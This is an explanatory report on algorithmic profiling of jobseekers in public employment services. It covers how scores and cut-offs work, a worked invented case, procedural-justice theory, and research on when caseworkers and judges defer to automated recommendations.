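# Caseworkers, algorithmic recommendations and fair procedure in public employment services

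## Profiling in employment services and the elements of a fair procedure

A public employment service registers unemployed people, checks that they keep to the duties that come with their benefits, and allocates help in finding work. The official who meets the jobseeker and signs the decision is the caseworker (some countries say clerk or counsellor). Many services now use profiling, in which an algorithm sorts jobseekers into groups by a score, usually a predicted chance of finding work or a risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworker sees the result before deciding and is formally free to decide otherwise. Whether caseworkers use that freedom affects the quality of decisions and whether jobseekers get a fair procedure, which is separate from getting a good outcome.

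### What the service decides, and why it rations help

An employment service can decide whether a person qualifies for benefit, how many applications she must send, how often she has to come in, and whether she gets a place on a labour market programme. These programmes provide coaching, training, subsidised work and similar help to some jobseekers but not others. In a survey of 78 services in 75 countries, 38 per cent of countries had the full range of support, with both income support and programmes, according to *Public Employment Services urged to boost response to labour market shocks* (2026), a release from WAPES, the world association of these services.

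Places on programmes are scarce because programmes and the time of the staff who run them are expensive. Gallagher and Griffin (2023), in *(in) Accuracy in Algorithmic Profiling of the Unemployed*, put the cost of programmes at up to 0.6 per cent of national income in some countries. They give an average of about 150 jobseekers per caseworker in the European Union, against the 100 that the International Labour Organization recommends. Greek counsellors had 665 clients each in May 2024, according to the OECD's *Digital solutions for vulnerable jobseekers*. When Jalvingh, Richardson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 European services in *Trends in PES*, 24 named limited staff as a current problem and 20 had lost staff since 2023.

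A service in this position can give everyone less help, serve people in order of arrival, make them queue, or treat them differently according to need. Profiling is a way of doing the last. The economic case for it is that it can reduce deadweight, the money a service spends on people who would have found a job anyway. If the service can identify those people early, it can spend the money on others. But this argument assumes that the programme helps the people who get the places instead. Gallagher and Griffin cite an analysis of 200 programme evaluations in which the average short-run effect was close to zero, and they suggest that the wrong people may be getting the places.

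Employment services score people to choose whom to check, as well as to allocate help. France Travail, the French service, is testing an algorithm that uses 26 criteria in each file to select people for checks, according to 24matins' *France Travail et l’IA des contrôles, pourquoi le sujet crispe* (2026). A wrong score there leads to an unwarranted inspection, while one in the allocation of help can deprive someone of a programme she needed, and she may never learn that a score was involved.

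### Three ways of sorting jobseekers

Public employment services were sorting jobseekers before they used algorithms. *Statistical profiling in public employment services* (Desiere, Langenbucher and Struyven, 2019) divides existing practice into caseworker judgement, fixed rules and statistical models.

Under caseworker judgement, the official interviews the jobseeker and forms a view. In Germany, as Desiere and colleagues described it in 2019, a caseworker talked to each newly unemployed person for an hour and then classed them as easy or hard to integrate. Junquera and Kern (2025) observe in *From rules to forests* that every counsellor in such a system has their own model, which is often implicit and unknown to anyone else. Two people with the same history can therefore get different answers in neighbouring offices, and no one can check why. The jobseeker does have the advantage of talking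 directly to the person who will decide her case.

Fixed rules replace that judgement with criteria that anyone can read. Until October 2018 the Flemish service aimed to see jobseekers under 25 within four months and everyone else within twelve. With equal schooling, a young person in Flanders was more likely to find work than a 55-year-old, so the rule reflected a political priority rather than an estimate of need. Rules can also become complicated. The Greek service sorts people into five groups based on about 30 questions, and its counsellors can move them to another group. Catalonia has fifteen groups and an employability score from 0 to 139, with weights that officials set by intuition. Junquera and Kern cite an evaluation in which caseworkers changed the group by hand in 20 per cent of cases. The policy brief *Algorithm Profiling in Public Employment Services (PES)* (2023) describes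 how Poland began using a points system in 2014 and dropped it in 2019 after a review found it unconstitutional.

A statistical model's weights come from data. The service collects records of past jobseekers whose outcome it already knows, such as whether they were still unemployed after a year. It then estimates how characteristics such as age, schooling and work history were associated with that outcome, and applies the resulting formula to people who have just registered. Körtner and Bonoli (2021), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Delivery of Public Employment Services*, name logistic regression, a standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes, as the most common choice. Some newer systems use random forests, which average the results of many decision trees. The number of inputs varies widely. The Flemish tool uses more than 400 characteristics, while the Dutch one uses 20 questions chosen from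 550 candidates.

Published accuracy rates mostly fall between 60 and 86 per cent, and the OECD gives 95 per cent for the Estonian tool. These figures are less informative than they seem. If one jobseeker in five becomes long-term unemployed, a model that labels nobody as high-risk is 80 per cent accurate but useless. Gallagher and Griffin make the general criticism that a single rate hides which mistakes a tool makes. A jobseeker wrongly classed as high-risk may have to sit through a programme she does not need, perhaps under stricter conditions, while one wrongly classed as low-risk goes without the help she needs. Errors can also fall unevenly across groups. A Flemish prototype was more accurate than the old rules (66 against 58 per cent) but more prone to discriminate against jobseekers of foreign origin.

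On current use, the counts depend on what one counts. In an OECD questionnaire of spring 2023, 78 per cent of services had a profiling tool of some kind, rule-based ones included, and roughly one in six had a tool that used AI. Gallagher and Griffin counted thirteen OECD countries with statistical profiling in the same year. The newest European evidence, which Jalvingh and colleagues gathered in 2025, is better on how the tools fit into the work:

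- In Norway a computer suggests a category, and the suggestion has no effect until a counsellor has assessed and confirmed it.
- The Dutch service profiles people digitally, but the counsellor may adjust the profile while talking to the client.
- Croatian counsellors do the final sorting themselves with a statistical tool as support.
- Estonia, which Desiere and colleagues had listed in 2019 among the countries relying on caseworkers, now reports entirely digital profiling.
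- Finland still does it all in person and expects to introduce an AI tool in 2027.

Nineteen of the 32 services use AI somewhere, but that figure takes in chatbots and document recognition and is no measure of profiling.

Sweden has the most contested current case. Its public employment service uses a "statistical assessment tool" to help decide who enters a programme named Prepare and match. The tool's inputs include country of birth, disability, sex, age and education. The Swedish data protection authority opened an investigation in November 2026, according to *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026), an article in the trade union magazine Kollega. One of the authority's five questions is whether the tool amounts to automated decision-making. A caseworker signs every decision, so the answer may well depend on how caseworkers use the tool's output.

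### One jobseeker, from registration to decision

Marta is an invented jobseeker, aged 52, who kept the books of a furniture firm until it closed. Her employment service is also invented, but its parts are real. Two of its cut-offs come from Flanders, where the lowest group has less than a 35 per cent chance of work within six months and the highest has a chance of 65 per cent or more. Its recommendations come from Sweden. The Swedish Public Employment Service's *How we assess your suitability for Prepare and match* lists the tool's three possible outcomes: the person is too close to the labour market for the programme, is suitable for it, or needs more in-depth support.

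Marta registers online. A questionnaire asks about her schooling, languages, last job and health. This is her first chance to describe her situation, and she can only pick answers from menus. She has a wrist injury that stops her typing for long stretches. She fears it will count against her, so she ticks "no health limitations".

Next the service adds information it already holds, including her employment record, her earlier spells of unemployment and the unemployment rate in her region. Nobody shows her the assembled file, so she cannot comment on it, and no caseworker has looked at it yet.

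The model then computes the score. With logistic regression, it adds up a weight for each characteristic to get a total *z* and converts that total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose Marta starts from a baseline of 0.20, gains 0.35 for her vocational diploma, 0.60 for nine years of unbroken work and 0.30 for a healthy regional economy, and loses 0.70 for her age. Her total is 0.75, which the formula converts to a chance of about 68 per cent of finding work within six months.

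The service has set its upper cut-off at 65 per cent, and Marta is above it. The system therefore attaches a recommendation to her file to refuse coaching because she is too close to the labour market. If her score had been three percentage points lower, the system would have recommended the opposite. She has no say at this stage either, because managers set the cut-off long before she registered.

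Two weeks later she meets her caseworker, who has read the recommendation. This is her first chance to speak freely, and she mentions her wrist. She also explains that the furniture firm ran on a home-made accounting system, so she has never used the software every vacancy now requires.

The caseworker has to handle these two pieces of information differently. The questionnaire has a field for health, so the caseworker can correct the entry and run the model again. If a health limitation carries a weight of −0.60, Marta's total drops to 0.15 and her probability to 54 per cent. The recommendation changes to "suitable" without the caseworker having to disagree with the system. The questionnaire has no field for the software, so running the model again will not take it into account. It can change the outcome only if the caseworker departs from the recommendation (an override). If Marta had objected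 that 65 per cent is an unreasonable threshold, the caseworker could perhaps have made an exception for her, but the threshold would have stayed the same.

Finally, the caseworker signs. This is her last chance to depart from the recommendation, and in Marta's service nothing takes effect without the caseworker's signature.

Real jobseekers do not always reach the meeting. The Greek service gives its most job-ready clients an automated action plan instead of counselling sessions. In Flanders the score determines whom counsellors contact first, and people in the better groups get attention as capacity allows. In both cases the score affects what help jobseekers get, or when they get it, before they have spoken to anyone, so a caseworker's willingness to override it comes too late to change those early effects.

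### Predictions and recommendations

Marta's 68 per cent is a prediction of what will happen, while "Refuse coaching" is a recommendation about what to do. People who work with these systems often confuse the two because the software tends to display them together.

Junquera and Kern separate a profiling step, which estimates something unknown about the person, from a decision step, which applies a principle for allocating places. The principle might be to help those at greatest risk first, to put people where they will gain most, or to give priority to the young because parliament wants it. Data cannot determine which principle to use. Körtner and Bonoli make the same point when they write that predictions "do not dictate the allocation".

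The two steps come apart even when everyone agrees that the aim is to get people into work. Write Y(0) for what happens to a person without a programme and Y(d) for what happens if she enters programme *d*. Ordinary profiling estimates the chance of work without help, Pr[Y(0) = work], given her characteristics. The benefit of the programme is a difference:

Pr[Y(d) = work] − Pr[Y(0) = work]

If coaching raises one man's chance of finding work from 20 to 22 per cent and another's from 50 to 62, ranking by risk gives the place to the first and ranking by benefit gives it to the second. There is evidence that the two rankings conflict in practice. According to a notice from STICERD, a research centre at the London School of Economics (*VOXEU Column by Johannes Spinnewijn and co-authors*, 2026), Sebastian Ernst, Andreas Mueller and Johannes Spinnewijn found that job search counselling gets people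 into work faster but does little for those at greatest risk of long-term unemployment. They propose combining predictions of risk and benefit, and finding different support for the people whom counselling does little to help.

Predicting benefit is harder than predicting risk, since nobody observes the same person both with and without the programme. Körtner and Bonoli describe early attempts in Canada, the United States and Switzerland, all since discontinued. The Canadian models often sent most clients to the same programme, and different models produced very different recommendations. In the OECD's 2023 questionnaire, only 34 per cent of services had a tool for directing people to particular programmes, and often this was just a profiling tool that assigned clients to streams of service by risk group.

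A caseworker can therefore disagree with the system in two ways. She may think the prediction is wrong for this person, as with Marta's missing software skills. Or she may accept the prediction of a 68 per cent chance of work but reject the service's proposed response, because coaching would be an inexpensive precaution against the 32 per cent chance of no work. An accurate model would resolve only the first kind of disagreement.

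### What makes a procedure fair

Procedural justice is the fairness of how someone reaches a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the decision itself. A jobseeker could get coaching through an unfair process or lose it through a fair one. The modern study of the subject starts with *Procedural Justice* (1975), in which the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker compared ways of settling disputes. They distinguished process control, which is control over the evidence and arguments presented to the decision-maker, from decision control, which is the power to determine the outcome. In their laboratory experiments, participants in simulated disputes rated a procedure in which the parties presented their own cases to a neutral judge as fairer than one in which the decision-maker ran the inquiry, whether they won or lost. People seemed willing to give up decision control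 as long as they kept process control.

By that standard Marta has no decision control, which is normal for anyone dealing with a public authority. Whoever designed the questionnaire has already chosen what counts as evidence, so she has little process control until the meeting, where she regains some of it.

Gerald Leventhal, also a psychologist, thought control was too narrow a basis for procedural fairness. In his 1980 essay, *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?*, he proposed six rules that people use to judge whether a procedure is fair. He expected people to weight the rules differently in different settings.

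| Leventhal's rule | What it asks for | In Marta's case |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same treatment across people and over time | The formula treats equal files equally; caseworkers may not |
| Bias suppression | No self-interest or fixed preconceptions in the decision-maker | A caseworker who has already read "refuse" may have made up her mind |
| Accuracy | Good information and informed opinion | The file has a wrong health entry and nothing on software |
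| Correctability | A way to change or reverse a bad decision | Someone must be able, and willing, to depart from the recommendation |
| Representativeness | Regard for the concerns of all the groups affected | Jobseekers rarely help to choose the questions or the cut-off |
| Ethicality | Respect for basic moral standards | Some people object to scoring by sex or country of birth at all |

The rules can conflict. Each time a caseworker overrides the recommendation, the decision may become more accurate and easier to correct, but it also becomes less consistent, since the next jobseeker with a file like Marta's may meet a stricter caseworker. People who defend statistical profiling as fair usually have consistency in mind, while those who defend the caseworker's discretion are thinking of correctability, so more data on prediction errors will not by itself settle their disagreement.

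Tom Tyler studied the question outside the laboratory. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about their dealings with police and courts, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. Their willingness to accept decisions and see the authorities as legitimate depended heavily on whether they thought the procedure was fair, even after accounting for whether they got what they wanted. In later work, he reduced the elements of a fair procedure to four. Voice is the chance to state one's case before the decision. Neutrality means that the official applies rules evenly and bases decisions on the facts. Respect means courtesy and regard for a person's rights, and trust is the belief that the official sincerely wants to do right by the people she deals with.

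Psychologists have disagreed about why voice matters. Thibaut and Walker gave an instrumental explanation, that people want to put their case because doing so may sway the result. Tyler and his colleague Allan Lind argued that being heard also tells people that they count as members of the community. Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in 1990 by letting some participants comment on a work target before the experimenter set it, others only afterwards, when comment could change nothing, and others not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did.

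That result is awkward for anyone designing an employment office. On a generous reading, Marta gains something from a respectful meeting even if she was never going to be offered coaching. But the result also means that an office could make people feel fairly treated by giving them a hearing that has no effect on the decision. This would not always work. In a 1987 study of people's encounters with police and courts, Tyler found that a chance to speak without influencing the decision helped people feel fairly treated only if they believed that the official was considering what they said. Robert Folger and others found that voice can backfire when people come to suspect that it is a sham. A feeling of fairness is also weak evidence that a procedure is fair if the person cannot see how the decision was made.

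The right to be heard is a person's legal right to comment before an authority takes a decision against her, and to have the authority consider her comments. An authority does not satisfy this right merely by making her feel heard.

The right to be heard does not entitle Marta to a favourable decision, and a caseworker who never departs from a recommendation has not necessarily ignored anyone. The caseworker may have weighed the software problem and concluded that 68 per cent was still about right, or she may have let Marta talk, nodded, and signed what was on the screen. The two meetings could look identical to Marta, and both end with the same letter. What is a hearing worth if the caseworker does not depart from the recommendation?

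## Why an official may defer, and how to tell deference from agreement

The value of the hearing depends on why the caseworker followed the recommendation. She defers if she follows it because the system gave it, without judging for herself that it was right. Employment services do not usually record whether a caseworker deferred or agreed, but they can count how often decisions depart from recommendations. People on both sides of the argument therefore use this override rate as evidence. Critics of Poland's former profiling system, for example, pointed to how rarely caseworkers changed a profile.

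### What an override rate leaves out

To override a recommendation, a caseworker has to disagree with it and then act on the disagreement. The rate is therefore a product:

override rate = share of cases in which she disagrees × share of those disagreements she acts on

Here, a caseworker disagrees with the system if she would have decided differently without its advice. Two hypothetical offices each handle 1,000 cases and override the system in 10, so both report an override rate of 1 per cent. In the northern office, caseworkers disagree with the system in 200 cases and override it in 5 per cent of them. In the southern office, they disagree in 10 cases and override it in all of them. As a result, 190 people in the north receive a decision that their caseworker would not have made without the advice, while nobody in the south does.

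Raji and Liu (2025) build the same split into a formal model in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. An official has a default decision, which she would make without advice, and a "responsiveness" *J*, the probability that she follows the recommendation when it differs from her default. She therefore keeps her default in a share 1 − *J* of disagreements. Decisions match recommendations 99 per cent of the time in both offices, but *J* is 0.95 in the northern office and zero in the southern office.

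Even the northern figure does not prove deference in all 190 cases. A caseworker who learns that the system rates Marta's chances highly may reasonably revise her view, since the model draws on the records of far more bookkeepers than she has met. *J* therefore includes officials who had good reason to change their minds as well as those who deferred.

### Why she might go along

The psychological explanation is automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves and to miss its errors. A caseworker makes an error of commission if she wrongly refuses Marta coaching because the system recommends refusal, even though Marta has explained her software problem. She makes an error of omission if she never asks about Marta's wrist because the system flagged nothing. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, found automation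 bias in experts as well as novices and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

Later work suggests that experts are less susceptible to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online participants on tasks they knew nothing about and had no stake in. Where experts did something close to their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point changed their answers after receiving advice much less often than members of the public did. Experienced caseworkers may well be less prone to the bias than laboratory participants, but this is a guess until someone tests caseworkers.

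Workload can also lead caseworkers to defer, even when they don't place too much trust in the system. Checking a recommendation takes time, and a counsellor with several hundred clients has little of it. Overriding one often takes extra work too. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this extra work in an experiment with 2,784 people in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables of company emissions, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and had to say whether the figure was right. Half of them also had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. This group accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, and their accuracy did not fall. An employment service that makes caseworkers justify each override in writing may deter bad overrides as well as good ones.

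A caseworker might also spot the error, have time to correct it and still sign, because a mistake made on the system's advice is easier to defend than one of her own. The best evidence for this comes from bail decisions. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied Kentucky, where judges could already be told whether a defendant's risk level was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, but the risk calculation stayed the same. Because the recommendation gave judges no new information, it should have had no effect if recommendations only inform. If they also spread the blame, judges should have become more lenient with low- and moderate-risk defendants, since they could now say that the legislature had advised leniency.

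Lenient decisions rose by about 50 per cent in those cases. Part of the rise may have come from another change, which required judges to consider risk levels that some had been ignoring. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient bail by 30 to 40 per cent in cases near the cut-off. The effort of overriding the recommendation is unlikely to explain this increase, because a judge only had to say a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk".

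Kentucky also shows that a high override rate can mislead. About 90 per cent of cases qualified for the lenient recommendation, but before the law judges had given lenient bail in only 32 per cent of all cases. If that share rose by half, to 48 per cent, judges would still be overriding the recommendation in roughly half the cases it covered. Anyone looking only at the override rate would conclude that judges were ignoring the recommendation, even though it was changing many decisions.

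Following an algorithm may not protect an official from blame. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, asked Americans about a judge who gives a repeat drunk driver probation, after which the driver kills a pedestrian. Respondents did not blame the judge less when an algorithm had recommended probation. In the first experiment, they blamed him slightly more than a judge who had no algorithm, whether he followed its recommendation or went against it. In the second, there was no difference. Some respondents seemed to think that a judge who followed the algorithm had abdicated his responsibility.

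Judges may still believe that they are safer following the advice, or they may worry about a more hostile audience than a survey panel. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards. An election does not make the software more persuasive, so fear of blame is the more likely reason. A caseworker answers to her supervisor, and what protects her from blame may depend on what the system displays. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, argue from a Swiss field experiment that a bare prediction can reduce that protection, because it shows the supervisor which cases should have been easy.

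*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) treats fear of blame as one reason a mistake is worse for someone who has departed from a default. Another is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain. If caseworkers measure losses relative to the recommendation, a mistake will hurt more when they have overridden it, even if nobody else ever opens the file.

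Their model can be applied to Marta. Let *q* be the caseworker's estimate, after reading the recommendation and hearing Marta, of the chance that Marta needs coaching. A wasted place costs *w*, and refusing someone who needed a place costs *m*. The caseworker does best to offer coaching when

q > w / (w + m)

Now suppose the system has recommended refusal, and that wasting a place against its advice costs her an extra Δ. She will offer coaching only when

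q > (w + Δ) / (w + Δ + m)

If *w* and *m* are both 1, the threshold is 50 per cent when Δ is 0 and 75 per cent when Δ is 2. With the higher threshold, a caseworker who is 60 per cent sure that Marta needs coaching will refuse it, even though she thinks refusing is probably a mistake.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as Δ grows, officials follow recommendations more and make worse decisions, because those decisions reflect less of what the officials know. In some settings, any recommendation is worse than none. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest withholding the recommendation when the algorithm is least certain. Their model also implies that when Δ is very large, the few remaining overrides should nearly all be right, since an official will risk an override only when she is sure. Bail judges do not fit this pattern. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang,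 2022) found that 90 per cent of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than chance.

All these accounts assume that a caseworker who does not override the system has gone along with it. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky gave reasons to doubt this. He argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers have more clients than they can serve properly, so they develop routines, and these routines become the policy that the public experiences. Such officials would probably treat a profiling tool as one more demand from above, using it where it helps and working around it where it does not. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published interviews with 23 criminal judges and other court officials in one US state. Judges there routinely ignored a risk assessment tool, and some officials did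 not know that their courtrooms were supposed to be using it.

A caseworker whose software requires a result for every client cannot ignore the software so easily, but she can change its inputs. A jobseeker might have Marta's software problem but healthy wrists. The questionnaire has no field for software, so a sympathetic caseworker could tick the box for a health limitation, run the model again and get "suitable". The records would then show that she followed the recommendation.

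Several of these explanations can hold in the same office. They differ in what should make caseworkers follow the system more or less:

| Explanation | More deference when | Less deference when |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The system has usually been right and its errors are hard to spot | Errors are obvious |
| Workload | Caseloads grow, or overriding takes extra steps | Accepting is as much work as overriding |
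| Protection from blame | Someone may trace a bad outcome to the caseworker | Nobody will find out how the case ended |
| Cost of leaving a default | The system proposes a definite action | The system makes no proposal in doubtful cases |
| Street-level discretion | The tool suits the caseworker's own routines | The tool gets in the way, though the records may not show it |

### Study designs that separate deference from agreement

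The simplest remedy is to ask the caseworker what she would decide before she sees the recommendation. Comparing her answer with the recommendation gives the number of disagreements, and comparing it with her final decision shows how many of them she acted on. In the northern office, this would reveal the 190 hidden cases. However, writing down a judgement requires her to form one, which she may then defend, so recording her view could reduce the deference that the researcher wants to measure.

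Researchers can also compute a recommendation for every case but show it only in a random sample. In the northern office, decisions would match the recommendation 80 per cent of the time when it was hidden and 99 per cent when it was shown, while in the southern office they would match 99 per cent of the time either way. The difference between the two rates in each office measures how much showing the recommendation changes decisions, without anyone having to question the caseworker. The Fribourg experiment that Arni and Körtner report used this method and also recorded each caseworker's own forecast beforehand.

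Raji and Liu warn that showing advice in only some cases may change how officials respond to it. In an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, one judge saw a risk score only for even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat all defendants alike might ignore a score that is available for only half of them, but rely on it if it were available for all. The experiment would then understate the effect of introducing the tool everywhere. Researchers could check for this by giving different officials the advice in different shares of their cases.

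Neither design shows whether a caseworker who changed her mind was right to do so. Advice that is wrong by accident helps to answer that question, because following it is hard to defend as learning from a better source. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, examines such a case in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score between 1 and 20. A technical fault fed some wrong inputs into the model, often zeros in place of a family's real history, so some of the scores they saw were wrong. Staff could still look up the correct records.

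Staff did not follow the wrong scores blindly. When the score on screen was too low, they were more likely to order an investigation than in cases where the same correct score was displayed properly. These investigations were also more likely to end in services for the family or a reopened case, which suggests that staff had good reason to order them. The one hint of automation bias came where the system wrongly displayed a flag requiring a supervisor's approval to close the case. Staff seemed more inclined to investigate these reports, but there were only 41 and the result was not statistically significant. It would fit the workload and blame explanations as well as automation bias.

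The fault did not affect scores at random, which limits what the study can prove. The scores that were too low tended to belong to families at higher risk, so staff may have opened some of the extra investigations because of that risk rather than because they noticed the error. Many of the staff had also learned the job before the tool existed, and people trained with the score always on the screen might be worse at noticing when it is wrong.

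Researchers can also use accidental errors to test whether officials follow bad advice more readily when it errs in one direction. Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Piehl studied mistakes made in calculating recommended sentences in Maryland. According to Fogliato and colleagues' summary of the study, judges became more lenient when a mistake made the recommendation for a violent offence too low, but tended to discount recommendations that were too high. A simple tendency to trust the recommendation would not produce that difference.

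### Wrong decisions and unconsidered cases

People who object to deference usually mean both that it produces wrong decisions and that nobody considered the person's case, and they tend to treat these as a single complaint.

Whether deference produces wrong decisions depends on who is right when the caseworker and the system disagree. Suppose the recommendation is right in 120 of the northern office's 200 disagreements and the caseworker is right in the other 80. Always following the system is then better than always overriding it, though 80 people still get the wrong decision. A caseworker could do better than always deferring only if she could tell which disagreements she was right about. The Allegheny staff apparently could, at least when the score was too low, but most of the bail judges in the 2022 study could not. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) hold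 that algorithms generally outperform people, and they treat the preference for a human decision-maker as an aversion that needs explaining. If algorithms also outperform caseworkers in employment services, the objection that deference produces wrong decisions is much weaker.

Good decisions require more than accuracy, though. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that the Allegheny tool, acting alone, would have sent 66 per cent of cases involving Black children to investigation and 51 per cent of other cases. Staff using the tool sent 62 and 53 per cent, which reduced the gap from 15 percentage points to 9.

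There is a serious argument that a more accurate algorithm also weakens the complaint that nobody considered the case. We want officials to listen because listening brings out facts that improve decisions. If a caseworker uses those facts so badly that her decisions get worse, Marta's hearing may lead to Marta missing the coaching she needed, or to someone else losing a place. Being considered by a tired or prejudiced official is not much of a benefit. Hearings also take hours that the service could spend helping people find work.

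The caseworker's forecast rests on comparing Marta with people the caseworker has met before, much as the 68 per cent rests on comparing her with people who have similar files. This weakens the common reply that the 68 per cent describes those people and not Marta herself. If the software problem does reduce Marta's chances, leaving it out makes the prediction less accurate, so the reply is a version of the complaint about wrong decisions.

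The better argument starts from a correct refusal. Suppose the system correctly predicted that Marta would find work in two months without coaching, and the caseworker signed the refusal without listening to her. Marta lost nothing she needed, but she can still object that the service asked for her account and then decided as if she had never given it, and that nobody could tell her why the software problem made no difference. A defendant whom a court convicts without hearing his defence has the same objection, even if he is guilty. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia suggest in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that procedural fairness may be the most critical objection to robot judges.

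A sceptic can answer that a place on a coaching course is much less serious than a prison sentence, and that courts hear the guilty because they cannot identify them beforehand. The second point has some force, because much of the value of hearing everyone comes from the cases in which the hearing changes the result. But a more accurate algorithm improves only the prediction, and someone still has to decide how the service should respond to it in Marta's case.

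Marta still has a complaint, but a narrower one, because she cannot insist that the caseworker follow their own forecast over a better one. She can expect the caseworker to take in what she says, check whether the file already reflects it, and change the decision if it matters enough. A caseworker could do all of this and still follow the recommendation in 99 cases out of 100.

Counting disagreements would not show whether a caseworker considers what the jobseeker says, because a caseworker who pays no attention to anyone may agree with the system every time. Even in the southern office, which has no hidden disagreements, many caseworkers might be ignoring jobseekers. A more direct test would be to keep the file and the recommendation the same, vary what the jobseeker says at the meeting, and see whether the decision ever changes.

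## Controlled experiments on how officials use automated advice

Researchers who invent a case know which decision the facts support, so they can plant wrong advice and count who follows it. They cannot do this with a real jobseeker, because nobody knows at the time whether coaching will help her. Much of the evidence on automation bias therefore comes from experiments in which students, online volunteers and professionals make decisions with no real consequences.

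### Wrong advice and contrary evidence

This research began in aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people flying a simple simulator with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and told them what to do. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had the computer's help, but it failed to announce six of the events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students with the computer knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

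Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Overestimating the aid's accuracy does not explain these errors, because they thought it was right about 82 per cent of the time, when it was right 94 per cent of the time.

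In Skitka's 1999 study, students with the automated aid averaged 88.67 correct responses out of 100 and those without it averaged 83.68, although the abstract says the students without the aid did better. Students with the aid gave about eleven more correct responses across the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer across the twelve on which it failed. If students had relied on the aid equally however often it failed, it would have stopped being useful once it failed on roughly one event in five. Many profiling tools are wrong more often than that, but caseworkers, unlike the students, have no infallible gauge to consult, so they would also make more mistakes without the tool.

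Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, extended the question to public administration. Their participants acted as board members of a Dutch secondary school who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. They read that the score was 95 per cent accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide whether to trust the score or the evaluation. Half read that an algorithm had produced the score, and half that consultants had.

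Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from an algorithm with advice from consultants because earlier experiments had compared algorithmic advice with no advice. Those experiments could not show whether people were deferring to an algorithm or to any expert who offered a number. The first two studies used ordinary citizens, who can sit on Dutch school boards, and the third used civil servants. An odds ratio above 1 means that people followed the algorithm more readily than the consultants.

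| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm | Followed the consultants | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.96 |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.16 |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 0.54 |

Only the third difference is statistically significant, and it is the opposite of what automation bias would produce. The civil servants took part a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused families of fraud with the help of an algorithm that used nationality. A third of them named the scandal when asked for an example of an algorithm in government. Among the 498 who did not know that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was smaller (6.9 against 8.8 per cent) and could have been due to chance. The scandal is therefore a plausible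 explanation, though people who follow such news may differ in other ways from people who don't.

These results are weaker evidence against deference than they look. The studies test whether people trust a machine more than a human expert, so an official who obeyed both without thinking would show no bias. In every group, between 77 and 89 per cent of participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. If the score was 95 per cent accurate, the participants' usual mistake may have been to rely on it too little.

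Wrong advice did far more damage in an experiment with benefits caseworkers. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, recruited 125 people from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help clients apply for food stamps but do not decide the applications. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance and varied their accuracy between participants, from 53 to 100 per cent.

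Caseworkers working alone got 49 per cent right. With the least accurate chatbots the figure was 57 per cent, and with the most accurate it was 76. The averages conceal what happened when a suggestion was wrong. On the 35 questions that some participants saw with a wrong suggestion, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Question | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
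| Easy | 75 | 85 | 30 |
| Medium | 54 | 79 | 22 |
| Hard | 22 | 68 | 13 |
| All 35 | 38 | 73 | 19 |

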